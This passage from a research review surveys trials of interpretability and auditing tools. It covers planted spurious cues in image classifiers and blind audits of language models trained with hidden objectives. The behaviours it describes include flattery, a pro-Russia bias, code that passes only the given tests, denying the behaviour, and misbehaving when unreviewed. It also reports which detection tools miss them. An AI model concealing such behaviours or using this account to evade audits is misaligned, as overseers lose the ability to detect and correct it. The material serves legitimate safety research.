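The study used separate measures for known cues, unknown cues and false alarms. The known-cue measure compared the reliant model's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The unknown-cue measure compared the reliant and clean models' maps of images without the cue, since similar maps would give the tester no warning. The false-alarm measure compared the clean model's map of an image containing the cue with both the reliant model's map and the ideal map, since a close match could lead a tester to conclude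 wrongly that the clean model relies on the cue.

The table gives the results for the plain gradient map and the tag. Identical maps score 1, and unrelated pictures score close to 0.

| Comparison | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: reliant model and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| False alarm: clean model and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| False alarm: clean and reliant models, tag present | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
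| Unknown cue: clean and reliant models, tag absent | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. For the dogs, the clean model's map was even closer to the ideal than the reliant model's. Guided backpropagation, the version of the gradient map that did best on known tags (0.76 to 0.88), also had the highest scores for false alarms. All four versions scored poorly on the blurred background (0.13 to 0.35), even when the tester knew about it.

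TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the tester named them, and it did not flag clean models, but it had difficulty detecting the blur. When the tester tried only ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for reliant and clean models were statistically indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues also generated concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of examples. Ranking the training images could reveal all three cues, but only if the tester started from an image that contained the cue.

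### Two hundred people with and without a warning

The same researchers asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

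| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people did not reject the reliant model, whichever explanation they saw. The explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but the influential training images lowered the clean model's rating by the same amount. When the cue was visible, only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the reliant model. People who were warned but saw only predictions rated the reliant model above the clean one.

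### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero et al., 2022) argues that these similarity measures are hard to interpret and can't be used to compare different types of explanation. In the last row of the gradient table, for example, the maps of the reliant and clean hand X-ray models have a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by a common rule of thumb. But that difference isn't a sign of reliance on the cue if the maps of two clean models differ as much. The paper also reports a simple test in which maps of random noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map.

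Their alternative replaces the person with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. With equal numbers of reliant and clean models,

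accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2

Guessing scores 0.5. A score of 0.8 could mean 80 per cent hits with 20 per cent false alarms, or 100 per cent hits with 40 per cent false alarms.

All the explanations scored above chance. On flat shapes, gradient-based maps scored 0.72 to 0.83 and influential training images scored 0.80 to 0.89. On rendered three-dimensional shapes, the maps scored at least 0.98 for all three cues (a small square, a stripe and random noise). They scored almost as high on images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class, although a person would see nothing unusual in those maps.

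These results don't contradict the study of 200 people, because Cardozo and colleagues measured how much information the explanations contain, while Adebayo and colleagues measured how well people could use it. The classifier had also learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue, an advantage that a tester looking for an unknown cue wouldn't have.

### Later trials on image models

Both trials used image classifiers from 2022 or earlier. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 cues in a larger classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Some cues were small patches, such as a smiley face, some were visual styles, such as wood grain, and the rest were ordinary objects. For example, a fork anywhere in a photograph made the classifier more likely to label it "cicada".

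Researchers tested 16 types of attribution map on images that contained a planted patch. Most did little or no better at locating the patch than an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. The researchers also tested nine methods that don't need images containing the cue. These methods construct pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the planted cue from eight options. People using the best method were right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Some of the planted cues were image styles, and none of the nine methods revealed them.

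Choosing from a list of eight options is easier than real discovery. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder challenge, in which entrants had to name four secret objects without a list. Two of the five entries named all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and the five entries together got 15 of their 20 answers right. Both winning methods looked for differences between the altered network and a clean one. A tester has no clean copy for comparison if the model learned the unwanted behavior in its original training.

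Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, used a language model that could generate and edit images to find the cues a vision model relies on. The language model proposed a cue, checked whether images with the cue scored higher than images without it, and revised its proposal if they did not. The researchers tested it on 130 simulated models, each combining an object detector with a second detector for the cue. For example, one scored birds higher if they were on a beach.

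The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of earlier methods, and became more accurate as the agent revised them. It did worse when the cues were counterintuitive, as with an apron detector that gave higher scores to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's biases limit the cues it considers. Redundant cues were again harder to find. When a simulated model needed two cues together, the agent found both in 80 per cent of cases, but when either cue was enough, it found both in only 20 per cent, probably because it stopped after finding one.

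### Blind audits of language models

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of pleasing reward models, then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that teams can find a hidden objective, but four teams are too few to give a good estimate of how often they would. Even if each team had only a 30 per cent chance of success, at least three of the four would succeed in about 8 per cent of such trials. The trial also used only one model, and the same people can't repeat it once they know the objective.

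Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and writing code that passes only the given tests. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of a language model, using either example conversations or documents that describe it, and trained the models not to admit to it.

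The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It then made ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if at least one matched the planted behaviour. The table gives average success rates over 16 runs per model.

| Investigator's tools | Success, % |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Continuing plain text, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0 |
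| Writing the user's messages, with many automatically written prompts | 53.2 |
| Continuing a given opening, with many automatically written prompts | 51.6 |
| The same three tools, with the investigator writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated audit | 30.9 |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools are black-box, which means they use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or change activations, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against admitting it. They slightly lowered the rate where that training was stronger.

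How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A trial that used only the easiest group would have made many of these tools look far more useful.

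These figures are only hit rates. Every model had a planted behaviour, and a run counted as successful even if its nine other predictions were wrong. The trial therefore doesn't show how often the investigator would report a problem in a model with no planted behaviour. False alarms would also be hard to define, because the original language model may already have had unwanted behaviours.

### Good evidence that investigators fail to use

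Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool by itself. They collected its outputs on fixed prompts and asked a language model to name the behaviour from those outputs alone. They found that a good score on this test did not guarantee that the tool would help the investigator. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Investigators sometimes didn't use a helpful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without automatic prompts, the investigator never used it. Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading the audit summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of these runs it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

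The investigator also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. When a model wrote code to pass only the given tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. When another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on, the audit summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the investigator interpreted it as flattery.

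The sparse autoencoder did help the investigator find another behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. On one model, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, which found features related to AI policy. But two of the black-box tools raised the count to 15. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators become more capable, so a low score may partly reflect the investigator's limits rather than the tool's.

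### Teaching the suspected behaviour with few parameters

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proposed a test based on how easily a model learns a behaviour. The tester trains it briefly on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but updates only a small random share, p, of the trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it openly. The measure is

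R = behaviour score after training a share p / behaviour score after training all the parameters

Kane and colleagues trained five language models to misbehave only when the prompt implied that nobody would review their answers, and trained a well-behaved control for each. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the models from their controls. When the researchers trained 5 per cent of the parameters, each misbehaving model learned its planted behaviour more fully than its control did. This method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the language model they were built from, even though the training examples were only related to the planted behaviours. The researchers had chosen these seven partly because the planted behaviour was clear before the test.

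They also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made one of Alibaba's Qwen models falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours. This is evidence that the method is not limited to planted faults, although the comparison involves only three behaviours.

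Limited-parameter fine-tuning can only test for a behaviour the tester already suspects, because the tester must supply examples of it. It removes the main obstacle in the hospital tag case, the need to know what triggers the behaviour. Most of the planted behaviours stood out best when p was 3 to 10 per cent, but failing to finish a task needed 10 to 50 per cent. When all the parameters are trained, models with and without the behaviour learn it about equally well. Kane and colleagues state that they have not established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates.

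### Are planted cues easier to find than natural ones?

A limitation of all these trials is that planted cues may not resemble natural ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planted cues could be easier to find because planting usually creates an unusually strong association. In the trial with the hospital tag, adding the tag had to change more than 85 per cent of predictions, whereas a natural cue might change only those that were already close. Planting a behaviour by brief additional training also tends to change a small, recognisable part of a language model's internal activity, which may make the behaviour easier to find. Researchers also plant only cues that they can describe.

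In other ways, planted cues may be harder to find than natural ones. Each planted patch appeared in only 1 training image in 3,000, whereas a car's brake light is visible throughout the demonstrations. A natural cue also usually has some connection with the right answer, which helps people guess it. Li and colleagues' agent found that a published image model recognised teachers partly by their classrooms. Most people would think to check that, but few would think to check whether a spoon suggests a lawn mower. The same agent did worse on counterintuitive cues, which supports this. Most natural faults in language models also arise without any training to stop the model from admitting them.

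These differences don't cancel predictably, so the hit rate for natural cues could be higher or lower than the rate for planted ones. Comparisons between methods are somewhat safer, but they can also change with how researchers plant the fault, as they did in the AuditBench results. Failures on easy cases are more informative. If a map can't distinguish a model that relies heavily on a visible tag from one that ignores it, we have little reason to trust the map with a weaker cue.

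### Policies and rewards learned from demonstrations

There appears to be no comparable trial, with hidden cues, clean controls, and testers who don't know which is which, for policies or rewards learned from demonstrations. The closest published work is *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), which describes a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning. People with no machine learning expertise watched two Space Invaders agents play and had to decide which was flawed. They did this with and without pictures of how the game would have to differ for the agent to choose another action.

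Choosing between two agents when one is known to be flawed is much easier than deciding whether a single agent is safe to deploy. People may also understand an agent without being able to judge it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that similar pictures helped people identify the strategies of Pac-Man agents but did not help them choose the right agent for a particular task.

Researchers have planted cues in cloned policies for other purposes. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input to test a cure for causal confusion, and Xing and colleagues matched camera viewpoints to tasks to study how shortcuts arise. For learned rewards, Gleave and colleagues built the Mirage reward with a flaw in a known place, but researchers searching for biases in language reward models had no complete list of them, so they could not count the ones they missed. A blind trial could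 use De Haan and colleagues' confounded policies as the models that rely on a cue and their control policies as the models that don't, but nobody seems to have used them that way.
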